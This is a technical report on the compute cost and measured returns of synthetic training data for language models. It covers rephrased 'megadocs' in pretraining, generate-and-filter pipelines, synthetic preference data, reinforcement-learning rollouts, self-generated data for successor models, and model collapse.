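Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried to train the best possible 300-million-parameter model from 200 million tokens of web text (164,000 documents), with no limit on training compute. They adjusted the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the regularisation (which limits memorising) until no single change helped. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article.

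They scored the student by its loss, the average error in predicting unseen web text. With real text alone the best loss was 3.55. With 32 rephrasings per document it was 3.41, and more rephrasings looked unlikely to lower it much further. To turn this into an amount of data, Kim and colleagues used a scaling law for students trained on D tokens of real text with unlimited compute:

loss = 1.30 ÷ D^0.23 + 1.89

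Solving for D at each loss and dividing gives the data efficiency:

((3.55 − 1.89) ÷ (3.41 − 1.89))^(1 ÷ 0.23) ≈ 1.47

Kim and colleagues report 1.48, and the small difference comes from rounding. The student did as well as it would have with 296 million real tokens instead of 200 million.

They then tried building longer documents, which they call megadocs. "Stitched rephrasing" puts all the rewrites of a document one after another, followed by the original, instead of shuffling them among unrelated texts as ordinary training would. This raised data efficiency to 1.64. In "latent thoughts", the generator writes short passages that go between the parts of a document and explain how each part follows from the one before. This raised data efficiency to 1.80.

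The rephrasings averaged 708 tokens, so 32 for each of 164,000 documents come to about 3.7 billion tokens. They gave the same benefit as 96 million extra real tokens, or about 39 rephrased tokens for each real one. The latent thoughts averaged 424 tokens.

| Method | Generated tokens | Data efficiency | Real tokens gained | Generated tokens per real token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rephrasings | 3.7 billion | 1.48 | 96 million | 39 |
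| Stitched rephrasings | 3.7 billion | 1.64 | 128 million | 29 |
| Latent thoughts | 2.2 billion | 1.80 | 160 million | 14 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the overhead assumed a rate of 1 to 1.

The rates in the table are averages over all 32 rewrites, but the early rewrites were worth much more than the late ones. Kim and colleagues report a loss of 3.456 for stitched rephrasing with only two rewrites per document, which corresponds to a data efficiency of about 1.29 under the same scaling law. The 232 million tokens generated for those two rewrites were therefore worth 58 million additional real tokens, a ratio of 4 to 1. The next 30 rewrites added 3.5 billion generated tokens and were worth about 70 million more real tokens, a ratio of 50 to 1.

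The rate therefore worsens as generation grows, but only for a fixed collection of text. A developer who finds new documents can start again at the better initial rate. Generating more text from the same documents takes more compute for each further gain, and with plain rephrasing the gains had nearly stopped at 32.

The overhead can obscure this, because a low overhead may only mean that the student trained for a long time. Writing the 3.7 billion tokens took the generator about 6×10^19 FLOP, excluding the compute for reading the sources. According to the settings Kim and colleagues list, the student with shuffled rephrasings trained on about 12.8 billion tokens, counting repeats, which takes 2.3×10^19 FLOP. The overhead is therefore about 2.6. Stitching the same rewrites together let the student train five times as long before it overfitted, which lowered the overhead to about 0.5 even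 though the generator did the same work.

### Why larger rephrasers stop helping

Evidence so far suggests that better rewrites don't require a generator nearly as large as the student. If they did, the compute needed for rewriting would grow with every new model. Maini and colleagues had Llama models of three sizes rewrite the same 10 billion tokens. Students trained on the 1-billion-parameter model's rewrites reached 47.3%, compared with 48.8% for the 3-billion model, 49.2% for the 8-billion model and 45.5% for the baseline.

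Their explanation is that a rephraser only has to transform facts already in the source, whereas a model that writes textbooks from memory has to know the subject. In another of their tests, four models from different developers rewrote the same text. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores of the four, but its rewrites made the best training data.

Niklaus and colleagues extended the comparison to generators of up to 27 billion parameters and students of up to 6.2 billion. A generator of 270 million parameters was too weak. Above 1 billion, generator size made little difference even for the largest student, except with one complicated prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting.

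The variety of a generator's output seems to matter more than the generator's size. Qwen 3 followed a mathematics prompt perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, but its texts were very alike: in a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 began with the same word. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet student models learned more from its messier output.

Rewriting takes little compute when the generator is much smaller than the student. If a rephraser with 3 billion parameters writes for a student with 300 billion active parameters, writing a token takes about 0.3% of the compute needed to train on it. Frontier developers are therefore probably limited more by how much a student can still learn from rewrites of each document than by the compute for generation. Maini and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for more sophisticated methods or harder benchmarks, and nearly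 all of this evidence comes from fairly easy tests.

### Two large runs

Figures for large public datasets are consistent with the view that rewriting text takes little compute. Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, used a 1.7-billion-parameter generator to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 H100 hours, at a rate of 33 million tokens an hour per chip. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter generator and took about 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion tokens. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained on FinePhrase scored higher than those trained on REWIRE. At FinePhrase's speed, producing the 6.5 trillion rephrased tokens used for Trinity Large would take about 200,000 H100 hours.

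SYNTH, a dataset from the AI company PleIAs, shows how much the student's size matters. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how PleIAs and its collaborators expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. Generating the final corpus took 6,145 H100 hours, although Niklaus and colleagues list it at about 4,000. PleIAs trained four models on the corpus, so an even split assigns 1,536 hours to each. Pretraining the 600-million-parameter model took 843 hours, so its overhead is about 1.8. If only that model had used the data, its overhead would have been 7.3.

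### Why the ratios differ so much

SynPro's rewrites seem to yield far more effective tokens per generated token than those of Kim and colleagues. If every SynPro rewrite were as long as its source, the three rounds for the smallest student would total about 4.8 billion generated tokens. They gained 27.5 billion more effective tokens than repeating the data did, which would be nearly six per generated token. Kim and colleagues needed 14 to 39 generated tokens for each effective token gained.

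Some of the gap comes from the definition. Yu and Xiong count fresh text that a student reads once, while Kim and colleagues count real text that the student can reuse many times, so each of Kim and colleagues' tokens is worth more. The definition can't explain the whole gap, however, because a SynPro student with 0.4 billion tokens of human text scored 47.8%, while a student that repeated 1.2 billion tokens scored 47.3%. By that comparison, SynPro stretched the text at least threefold, even though the other student could reuse its text freely.

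The choice of test probably explains more. Yu and Xiong scored students on multiple-choice questions, while Kim and colleagues scored them on predicting ordinary web pages. Much of Yu and Xiong's generated text consists of questions and answers, and their reward also favours text that helps with instruction-following tasks.

Yu and Xiong also measured loss on web text for the 1.1-billion-parameter student, which fell from 2.855 with repetition to 2.771 with SynPro. Under the scaling law that Kim and colleagues used, this is a data efficiency of about 1.5, almost the same as their figure for plain rephrasing. The estimate is rough because the law comes from different students and much less text. But it suggests that the same method can match the effect of 3.7 times as much text on one test and 1.5 times as much on another.

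On average, the 2-billion-parameter SynPro student beat one trained on fresh text. It scored higher on hard science questions (44.2% against 40.8%) but lower on choosing a sensible ending for an everyday passage (53.9% against 56.5%), so rewriting replaced fresh text for some skills but not others.

Effective tokens also exaggerate small differences once accuracy levels off. Student models with 400 million parameters scored 51.2% after 48 billion fresh tokens and 51.3% after 61 billion, so a method that raised accuracy from 51.2% to 51.3% would be counted as adding 13 billion effective tokens.

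Other published ratios measure training speed. With BeyondWeb in the mixture, an 8-billion-parameter student needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, which is 7.7 times faster. It was 2.7 times faster than with a strong rival synthetic dataset. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites speedups of 5 to 10 times from mixing in about 30% rephrased text. These figures measure how much training compute rewriting saves when a developer has plenty of text, but not how much more training a developer who has run out of new text can get by rewriting what it already has.

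In a forecast that assumes data grows with the square root of compute, stretching text 1.5 to 1.8 times supports about 2 to 3 times more compute, and stretching it 3.4 to 5.2 times supports about 12 to 27 times more.

It isn't clear whether the gains from rewriting grow or shrink as students get larger. SynPro's gain shrank from 5.2 to 3.4 between the smallest and largest students, and one of the studies that *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* summarises found that synthetic text becomes less effective in larger models. But when Kim and colleagues trained a student five times larger on the same text, its loss improved more. The largest student in any of these data-limited experiments had 2 billion parameters. In SynPro and the megadocs work, the generator had also learned from text that the student never saw, so some of the gain may come from knowledge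 outside the collection.

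## Generating new examples and checking them: measured returns after pretraining

After pretraining, developers want a model to get better at skills such as programming, mathematics and operating software, and often nobody has written examples that a model could rephrase. They therefore have a model generate new problems, worked solutions or records of whole tasks. A new solution has no source document to compare it with, and training on wrong solutions may teach the student model to make mistakes, so much of the compute goes to checking which examples are right.

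### What a kept example costs

The basic method is generate-and-filter:

1. A generator writes many candidate answers to a task.
2. A checker tests each candidate. The checker may be a test suite, proof-checking software or, for most other work, another language model acting as judge.
3. The developer discards the candidates that fail.
4. The student trains on the ones that pass.

The developer pays for every candidate, including the failures, so:

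cost per kept example = (cost of generating a candidate + cost of checking it) ÷ acceptance rate

A generator that succeeds on half of its attempts needs, on average, two candidates for each example kept, while on tasks where it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs a thousand. Each candidate may also take more compute on harder tasks, which tend to need longer answers.

Checkers make mistakes too, and their mistakes do more damage on hard tasks. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, and f the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the filter lets through. If the filter never rejects a right candidate:

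share of kept examples that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose both are 1%. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The filter keeps the 100 right ones and 99 of the wrong ones, so half of what the student trains on is wrong. The same filter would do almost no harm on easy tasks:

| Candidates that are right | Candidates per kept example (f = 1%) | Kept examples that are right | Candidates per right example |
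|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 92% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9% | 1,000 |

The number of candidates generated per kept example levels off at about 100, because by then most of the examples that pass the filter are wrong. A developer who tracked only that number might conclude that the compute needed to produce data had stabilised, while the compute needed per correct example was still rising tenfold at each step.

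A second filter can solve this problem with little extra compute, because it only has to check what the first one passed. In the 1% case, another filter with a 1% false-pass rate would raise the share of right examples from 50% to 99%. But the second filter has to make different mistakes from the first. Running the same judge model again probably won't help much, since it is likely to pass the same wrong answers.

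### A filter that adds 5% to the compute

Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, built training data for predicting whether suppressing one gene in a cell makes the activity of another gene rise, fall or stay the same. Finding this out normally takes days of laboratory work. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write out its reasoning and an answer for about 50,000 such cases.

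Stoisser and colleagues had no laboratory results to check against, so they filtered examples by the consistency of Gemini's answers. Gemini answered each question nine times, and a small model measured how closely the other eight agreed with the main answer. The score also included how confident Gemini was in its wording. They then kept the 10% of examples with the best scores in each of the three answer categories.

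They put generation at 95 GPU-hours and the comparisons at 4.4, so the comparisons added only 4 to 5%. But the developers also generated eight of the nine answers per example only for filtering, then discarded nine examples in ten. By the formula above, a kept example took about 94 times the compute of a single answer.

The filter raised the share of right answers only from 42% to 45%, which means it was just 1.13 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. (An appendix gives 22% and 25% for what appears to be the same data.) The student model, Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained more than this suggests. It scored 40% before training, 48% after training on a random tenth of the generated examples, 52% after training on all of them, and 57% after training on the filtered tenth. Training on examples that agreed with laboratory results gave 62%.

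Stoisser and colleagues also had a biologist annotate two sample answers. The consistent one reasoned soundly throughout, while the inconsistent one misidentified a gene at the start and built on the error. So the filter may have improved the reasoning more than the final answers, though two samples are weak evidence. Compute was not a serious obstacle here, because even at 94 times the compute of one answer, a kept example took only about 0.02 GPU-hours, which is tiny compared with days of laboratory work.

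### Human judgements against generated ones

In preference data, each example pairs two replies and marks the better one. Developers use this data to train models to give replies that people like. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared spending the same amount of money on human and on generated preferences. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful replies in conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

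For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both sides of a conversation, starting from a randomly chosen persona, and ended with two candidate replies. Qwen3-32B compared the replies 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote decided which was better. The human data came from published collections of people's choices. Banerjee and colleagues priced this data at $1.30 an example, based on what an earlier project had paid its workers.

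A synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, at a cloud provider's prices. Nearly all of this was for judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16 and judging them cost $1,053. For summarisation the figures were $13 and $2,112. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority. With one vote per pair, the labels would usually have been the same and the helpfulness dataset would have cost about $50.

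They then spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind of data and scored each trained model by how often another judge model preferred its reply to a reference reply. $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. At every budget where they tried both, synthetic data did at least as well as human data.

But its advantage stopped growing early. After the first few hundred dollars, more synthetic data added little. One model, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 88% to 79% on helpfulness at the $1,000 level, where more of its replies also broke off mid-sentence.

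On helpfulness, human data caught up with synthetic data only at $13,000, which bought 10,000 examples. At that budget, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Banerjee and colleagues describe this budget as roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one synthetic data needed. But they tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have caught up at a much smaller one. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama-3.1-8B reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds of data generally did worse than using the better one alone.

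On helpfulness, 10,000 human examples did about as much as 20,000 to 40,000 synthetic ones, which would cost $200 to $400. Two to four synthetic examples for each human one is a good rate, but it holds only up to the plateau, and for those two models, generating more never matched the best human result. Banerjee and colleagues suspect the limit comes from using one small generator and one judge. They did not try stronger ones, so their result may be a poor guide to what a frontier developer would get.

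The scoring could also favour synthetic data, since a language model both labelled that data and graded the results. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. The grading model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. This is some reassurance, though the sample is small.

### Reinforcement learning as generate-and-filter

Reinforcement learning runs the same steps in a loop. A checker scores the model's attempts at a problem, an update makes the better ones more likely, and the updated model tries again. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this takes so much compute because the model changes with every update and has to keep producing new attempts instead of reusing old ones, whereas pretraining uses fixed text. In the overhead formula, m (the number of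 training runs that share the data) therefore cannot rise above about 1.

Most of the chip time goes to generating these attempts. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that this took 58% to 71% of each training step for a model with 7 billion parameters. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at up to 70% of computing resources when attempts can run to 16,000 tokens. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapted existing models to reason in Cantonese, the share was 81% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The project's main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for its other training stages combined. Checking took almost no time. In an earlier, shorter stage, scoring the attempts over 150 steps took 0.003 hours out of about three or four.

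Generation is a much smaller share of a step when measured in FLOP than in time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures as Epoch AI, 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, and adds 2 more for running it through a frozen reference copy of the model. Generation is then a fifth of the total FLOP, and the generation overhead is 0.33. In the two *CantoneseLLM v2* runs, generation took about four and six times as long as everything else in the step. Two forecasters could therefore differ by a factor of more than ten on the generation overhead of the same run if one counts FLOP and the other counts chip-hours.

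Some of that chip time is idle. In one step that *EfficientRollout* timed, 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds but the last took 123 seconds, and most of the chips' capacity went unused during the wait. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports the same problem: its average attempt was about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384. Better scheduling could recover part of this time, so the overhead in chip-hours may fall even if the amount of computation stays the same.

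Reinforcement learning also gets more expensive as tasks get harder, for much the same reason as generate-and-filter. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had their model attempt each problem 16 times. The update depends on how each attempt compares with the average for that problem, so if all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, the model learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

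chance that a problem is informative = 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

At a success rate of 10%, about 81% of problems are informative. At 1%, only 15% are, and it takes about 108 attempts to get one informative problem. At 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 attempts. Problems that the model has mastered also waste compute, and Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping any that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

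A developer can also replace uninformative problems with new ones until the batch is full, as the widely used training method DAPO does. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) found that DAPO generated three times as many attempts per step as GRPO, a simpler method, and that each step took 1.83 times as long on a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Generating the tasks a model can half solve

If half-solved tasks teach the most, a developer can generate more of them. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RODS*, starting with 400 existing tasks. Their 4-billion-parameter student model was learning to carry out requests with software tools, such as adding fuel to a car and then working out whether it could reach another city.

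The student attempted each task 16 times. Tasks on which its average score fell between 0.20 and 0.85 became seeds for new ones. For each seed, a 32-billion-parameter generator planned a similar sequence of tool calls, ran it in a simulator and wrote the user's requests. It then rewrote the requests together to make sense as one conversation, and judged the result. This took 9 to 15 model calls per task. The system removed generated tasks from the pool once the student had mastered them.

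About 63% of the new tasks passed the judge, compared with about 12% without the rewriting step. Rewriting raises the number of calls per task from eight to nine but cuts the number per accepted task from about 67 to 14. If every call uses the same amount of compute, this is an almost fivefold saving. Acceptance rates therefore depend on how well the pipeline works as well as on how hard the tasks are.

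Generating the tasks took as many chip-hours as training the student, 448 GPU-hours each, which is an overhead of 1. Fang and colleagues note that the overhead in FLOP is lower, since generation needs no backward pass. Their GPU-hour figure for generation also covers the whole 56-hour run, including any time the chips were idle.

The student scored 56.0% on held-out tasks, compared with 50.0% when it trained on the 400 original tasks alone. A model of the same size from another group's pipeline, trained on 17,000 generated examples, scored 56.5%. The *RODS* student had only about 800 tasks in its pool at a time, so Fang and colleagues describe this as a 20-fold reduction in data.

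The 20-fold figure deserves some caution because the two students had different training methods as well as different data. The *RODS* pool also changed during the run, and the system generated more than 800 different tasks in total. If those came on top of the 400 originals, the reduction is nearer 14-fold. Fang and colleagues also give no measurement of the compute used for the 17,000 examples, so compute may not have fallen by the same factor as data.

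Their controlled comparisons are better evidence. The student scored 51.25% when they picked the seeds at random instead of choosing half-solved tasks, so the extra tasks alone added about one point and choosing the right seeds added nearly five. The gains diminished once the pool held more than 200 generated tasks. Using a stronger model as the generator did not help (55.25%), much as rephrasers in pretraining stopped producing better rewrites beyond a certain size.

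### What reinforcement-learning compute buys

Developers can keep scaling up reinforcement learning after they run out of fresh text, so a forecaster needs to know how its returns compare with those of pretraining. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates this from charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Raising the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took either 100 times more inference or about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. In general, Ord finds that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as a threefold increase in inference.

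To compare this with pretraining, Ord assumes that 1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more pretraining compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would then take about a million times more reinforcement learning, or 1,000 times more for each factor of ten. The conversion is the weakest part of the estimate. Other measurements imply that matching a tenfold increase in pretraining takes between 14 and 100 times more inference, which would mean between about 200 and 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

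Ord attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a problem may receive a single score. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Early gains from reinforcement learning took relatively little extra compute because developers started from so little. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero as for pretraining. A tenfold increase from there would have added about a third to total training compute, and the next tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about 3.5. Ord thought in 2025 that developers were close to the point where further increases would greatly raise the total, and that a chart from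 the AI company xAI suggested its Grok 4 model had already reached it.

These estimates describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and methods can change the returns a lot. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model and a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

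share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one fit, B is about 2. Tripling the compute from the halfway point then gives 90% of the possible gain, and increasing it tenfold gives 99%, after which more compute adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

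The ceiling rose from 52% to 61% in one test when the model's last layer used more precise numbers, with no change in the data. Longer attempts and a larger model also raised it, and the larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The curve therefore describes one model with one method and one set of problems. Part of the ceiling may reflect a shortage of new problems, since adding compute here meant repeating the same ones.

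Video games don't have that shortage, because software can generate new levels without limit. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two such games and scored them on the Elo scale. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 points, enough for the new agent to outscore the old one in nearly four games out of five. The best way to use a tenfold increase was to train a model about 2.7 times larger on about 3.6 times more experience, close to the square-root rule for pretraining. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law like this. In one of their games, the best model size temporarily shrank as compute grew, which they connect to the agent learning some skills at the expense of others.

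Shen and colleagues studied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, measuring the compute for both in FLOP. They trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, which have a single correct solution. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the share of puzzles solved by a fixed amount. That amount was larger for models pretrained on more games, so a shortage of pretraining data would also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning.

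Under their fitted law, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises slowly, from about 20% to 28% over the range they studied. The poor returns to reinforcement learning therefore matter less while pretraining can still grow, because a developer can increase both together. If pretraining runs out of data, all further gains have to come from reinforcement learning, and rates like Ord's apply in full. The chess evidence is only suggestive for frontier models, although a 1-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues trained on mathematics text behaved similarly.

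They also counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On that measure, reinforcement learning hardly improved the larger models, and additional pretraining often helped more. Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable on puzzles they could already sometimes solve. On hard puzzles, it brought out some correct moves that the models had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

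Generate-and-filter needs only one correct candidate per task, so the any-of-16 measure is the relevant one for a generator. If the chess result carries over, reinforcement learning would raise the generator's acceptance rate, and so reduce the compute needed per kept example, but it would not add many tasks for which the generator can produce a correct example.

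## When a model must generate data for its own successor

In most of the experiments so far, the generator had trained on far more text than the student. Llama 3.1 8B, which rewrote web pages for the megadocs experiments, had trained on trillions of tokens, while its student had 200 million. Some of the student's improvement could therefore come from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output. A frontier developer has no stronger model to distill from, so a forecaster who applies these rates to frontier training needs to know how much of the gain would remain without one.

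### How much of the gain is borrowed knowledge

Kim and colleagues used an outside generator because a model pretrained on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow an instruction to rewrite a page. They worried most about distillation with latent thoughts, where the generator explains how a document continues and can easily add information from its own training. But they give several reasons to think distillation doesn't account for all the gains.

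One reason is that with all three methods, the larger student's loss fell by at least 0.06 more than the 300-million-parameter student's. If the gains came from the gap between a strong generator and a weak student, a stronger student should have gained less. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because both students had the same 200 million tokens of human text. The larger one was therefore just as short of knowledge, and it could absorb more of whatever the generator added.

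Kim and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which the generator has the same size and training text as the student, and writes freely. When they averaged the predictions of many such students, the loss approached 3.32 as they added more students, against 3.31 for ordinary models, so the generated text added nothing beyond the benefit of averaging. With Llama's rewrites, the limit was at least 0.12 lower. Kim and colleagues think this suggests that rewriting has a different kind of benefit, but it also fits the distillation explanation, because the self-distilled text was the only kind whose generator knew no more than the student. Llama also had a source document and the self-distilled generator didn't, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

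Yu and Xiong tried to keep outside knowledge out of SynPro by rewarding the generator for staying faithful to its source. A rephrased document had to be close in meaning to the original, keep its structure and be at most 1.25 times as long. For reformatted documents, a small model trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini judged whether the source supported the answers. Without this reward, the smallest student's gain over repetition dropped from 5.2 times to 2.1. If borrowed knowledge were the main source of the gain, letting the generator add more of it should have helped. But this generator had only about 1 billion parameters and often made up answers, so the result is weak evidence of what a more knowledgeable generator's additions would do.

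In their most useful test, they replaced the generator with the student itself. They took the 400-million-parameter model that had been trained only on repeated passes over the human text, taught it to follow instructions and gave it the same reinforcement learning. Its rewrites produced a gain of 4.8 times, which kept nearly all of the benefit. The models that scored the rewrites still came from outside and had been trained on far more text, but they brought in less outside information than an outside generator would, since a score carries much less information than a document.

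Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, used Llama 3.1 8B as both generator and student. The model wrote up to 840 million tokens of rephrasings from 1.3 million tokens of articles and then trained on them. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the originals. Each doubling of the rephrasings added about the same accuracy, so each further point required generating more text than the last. On an anatomy exam, with a textbook as the source, rephrasing added at most 3.0%, while letting the model look up passages added 12.6%. Kotha and colleagues suspect that rephrasing works best when the questions come directly from the text.

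As in the earlier comparisons of rephrasers, a larger generator made little difference. Rephrasings from a 70-billion-parameter model helped the student only 1.2% more than the student's own rephrasings did. A developer without a stronger generator therefore loses little, but repeating the process with the improved model as generator would also add little. Kotha and colleagues conclude that recursive self-improvement by this route looks less feasible.

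### What smaller developers can borrow

Developers behind the frontier can instead train on the output of the leader's models. For companies with about a tenth of the leader's compute, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates from patchy evidence that this makes their compute go several times further across a broad range of tasks, and much further on narrow ones. Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

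Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it, and that it helps a company catch up with the leader but not overtake it. Small students also perform much worse than their teachers. A student with 7 billion parameters trained on R1's output scored 49.1% on a test of PhD-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1.

Most public evidence on synthetic data comes from followers that use generators from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Google. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, point out that even methods described as self-improvement often rely on seed data or help from another model. How far a forecaster should discount the published rates depends on the task. The SynPro test suggests a small discount for rewriting, where the facts come from the source. The discount could be much larger for new solutions to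 hard problems, because the generator has to supply the knowledge.

### Whether processing data can add information

There is a more basic objection to a model teaching its successor. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about the world. Let W be some fact about the world, X the human text that bears on it, and Y the synthetic text that a generator makes from X. If the generator's only access to W is through X, then:

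I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I(X; W) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. The inequality holds for any processing, including processing that uses random choices. If no text records who won a village election, no amount of rewriting will reveal the winner.

However, the theorem doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. A learner with unlimited computation would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from X, but a real model hasn't, so it can learn from text in which something else has worked them out.

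A small game illustrates this. Two players take turns to remove one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. These rules determine the winner from any pile, if both play well:

- With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins.
- With four, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses.
- With five, six or seven, the player to move leaves four and wins.
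- With eight, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the player to move loses.

A program can label thousands of piles this way. The labels contain no information beyond the rules, but a student model trained on them can learn that multiples of four lose, and then play well without searching. AlphaGo Zero's self-play data was useful for the same reason.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this reply measurable. The shortest description of a dataset that a learner can use within a fixed compute budget consists of a model and whatever in the data the model fails to predict. The paper calls the length of the model part epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure there is for that learner to absorb. A rough estimate is the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss, so data has high epiplexity if the loss falls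 a long way over a long time.

The compute that goes into generating data can be a poor guide to how much a student learns from it. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that update by a fixed rule. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. The model learned rule 15 almost at once and then had nothing left to learn. It made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random to a learner with limited compute. On rule 54, the loss kept falling as compute grew. The three generating programs were nearly identical and took the same compute to run.

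In another experiment, they trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which is easily worked out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players had reached it. After further training on new tasks, the two models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first model was much better at judging which side had the better position. Kim and colleagues found that stitched megadocs work best with the original document last, and they suggest a similar explanation, that recovering a detailed original from looser rewrites is harder than the reverse.

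Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, but Finzi and colleagues caution that this structure may be irrelevant to the developer's task. Epiplexity also depends on the learner. In a further test with rule 54, models with enough compute simulated the rule directly, and epiplexity dropped. Data that spells out a rule's consequences is less useful to a model that can derive them itself. Finzi and colleagues think such sudden drops are uncommon with natural data.

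The reply is strongest where the generator has exact rules, as in games, formal proofs and code. A language model writing about medicine relies on what it has learned, and if some of that is wrong, the data it generates will also contain conclusions drawn from those errors.

### Model collapse

If each model trains on the last one's output, such errors can accumulate. In the best-known test, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a training set for the next model, and repeated this for nine generations. The text got steadily worse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed, a process now known as model collapse.

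Rare material disappears first because every training set is a finite sample. Suppose one document in a million mentions a fact, and the generator reproduces that frequency exactly. If it writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a model trained only on those documents could not learn it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the data fully, and training may not find the best version of the model. Each generation inherits all three kinds of error and adds its own.

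According to *Context Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues proved a stronger result, that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop further data from improving a model, and that larger models can make the problem worse. The theorem is about whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows without limit, so it is compatible with Trinity Large having trained on a mixture that was nearly half synthetic. Even if a mixture eventually stops improving a model, it can still beat the alternatives available now, which for a developer limited by data are repeating the same text or training on less.

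*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could collapse and still be better than one the developer could train without synthetic data, because that much natural data may not exist.

One remedy is to keep human data in the mixture. By 2026 researchers broadly agreed that enough of it prevents collapse, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed proportions appear insufficient and that the amount needed is still unknown. The megadocs experiments give some idea of the benefit. Under the scaling law that Kim and colleagues used, two stitched rewrites per document gave a data efficiency of about 1.29 with a separate stream of human text and about 1.08 without one.

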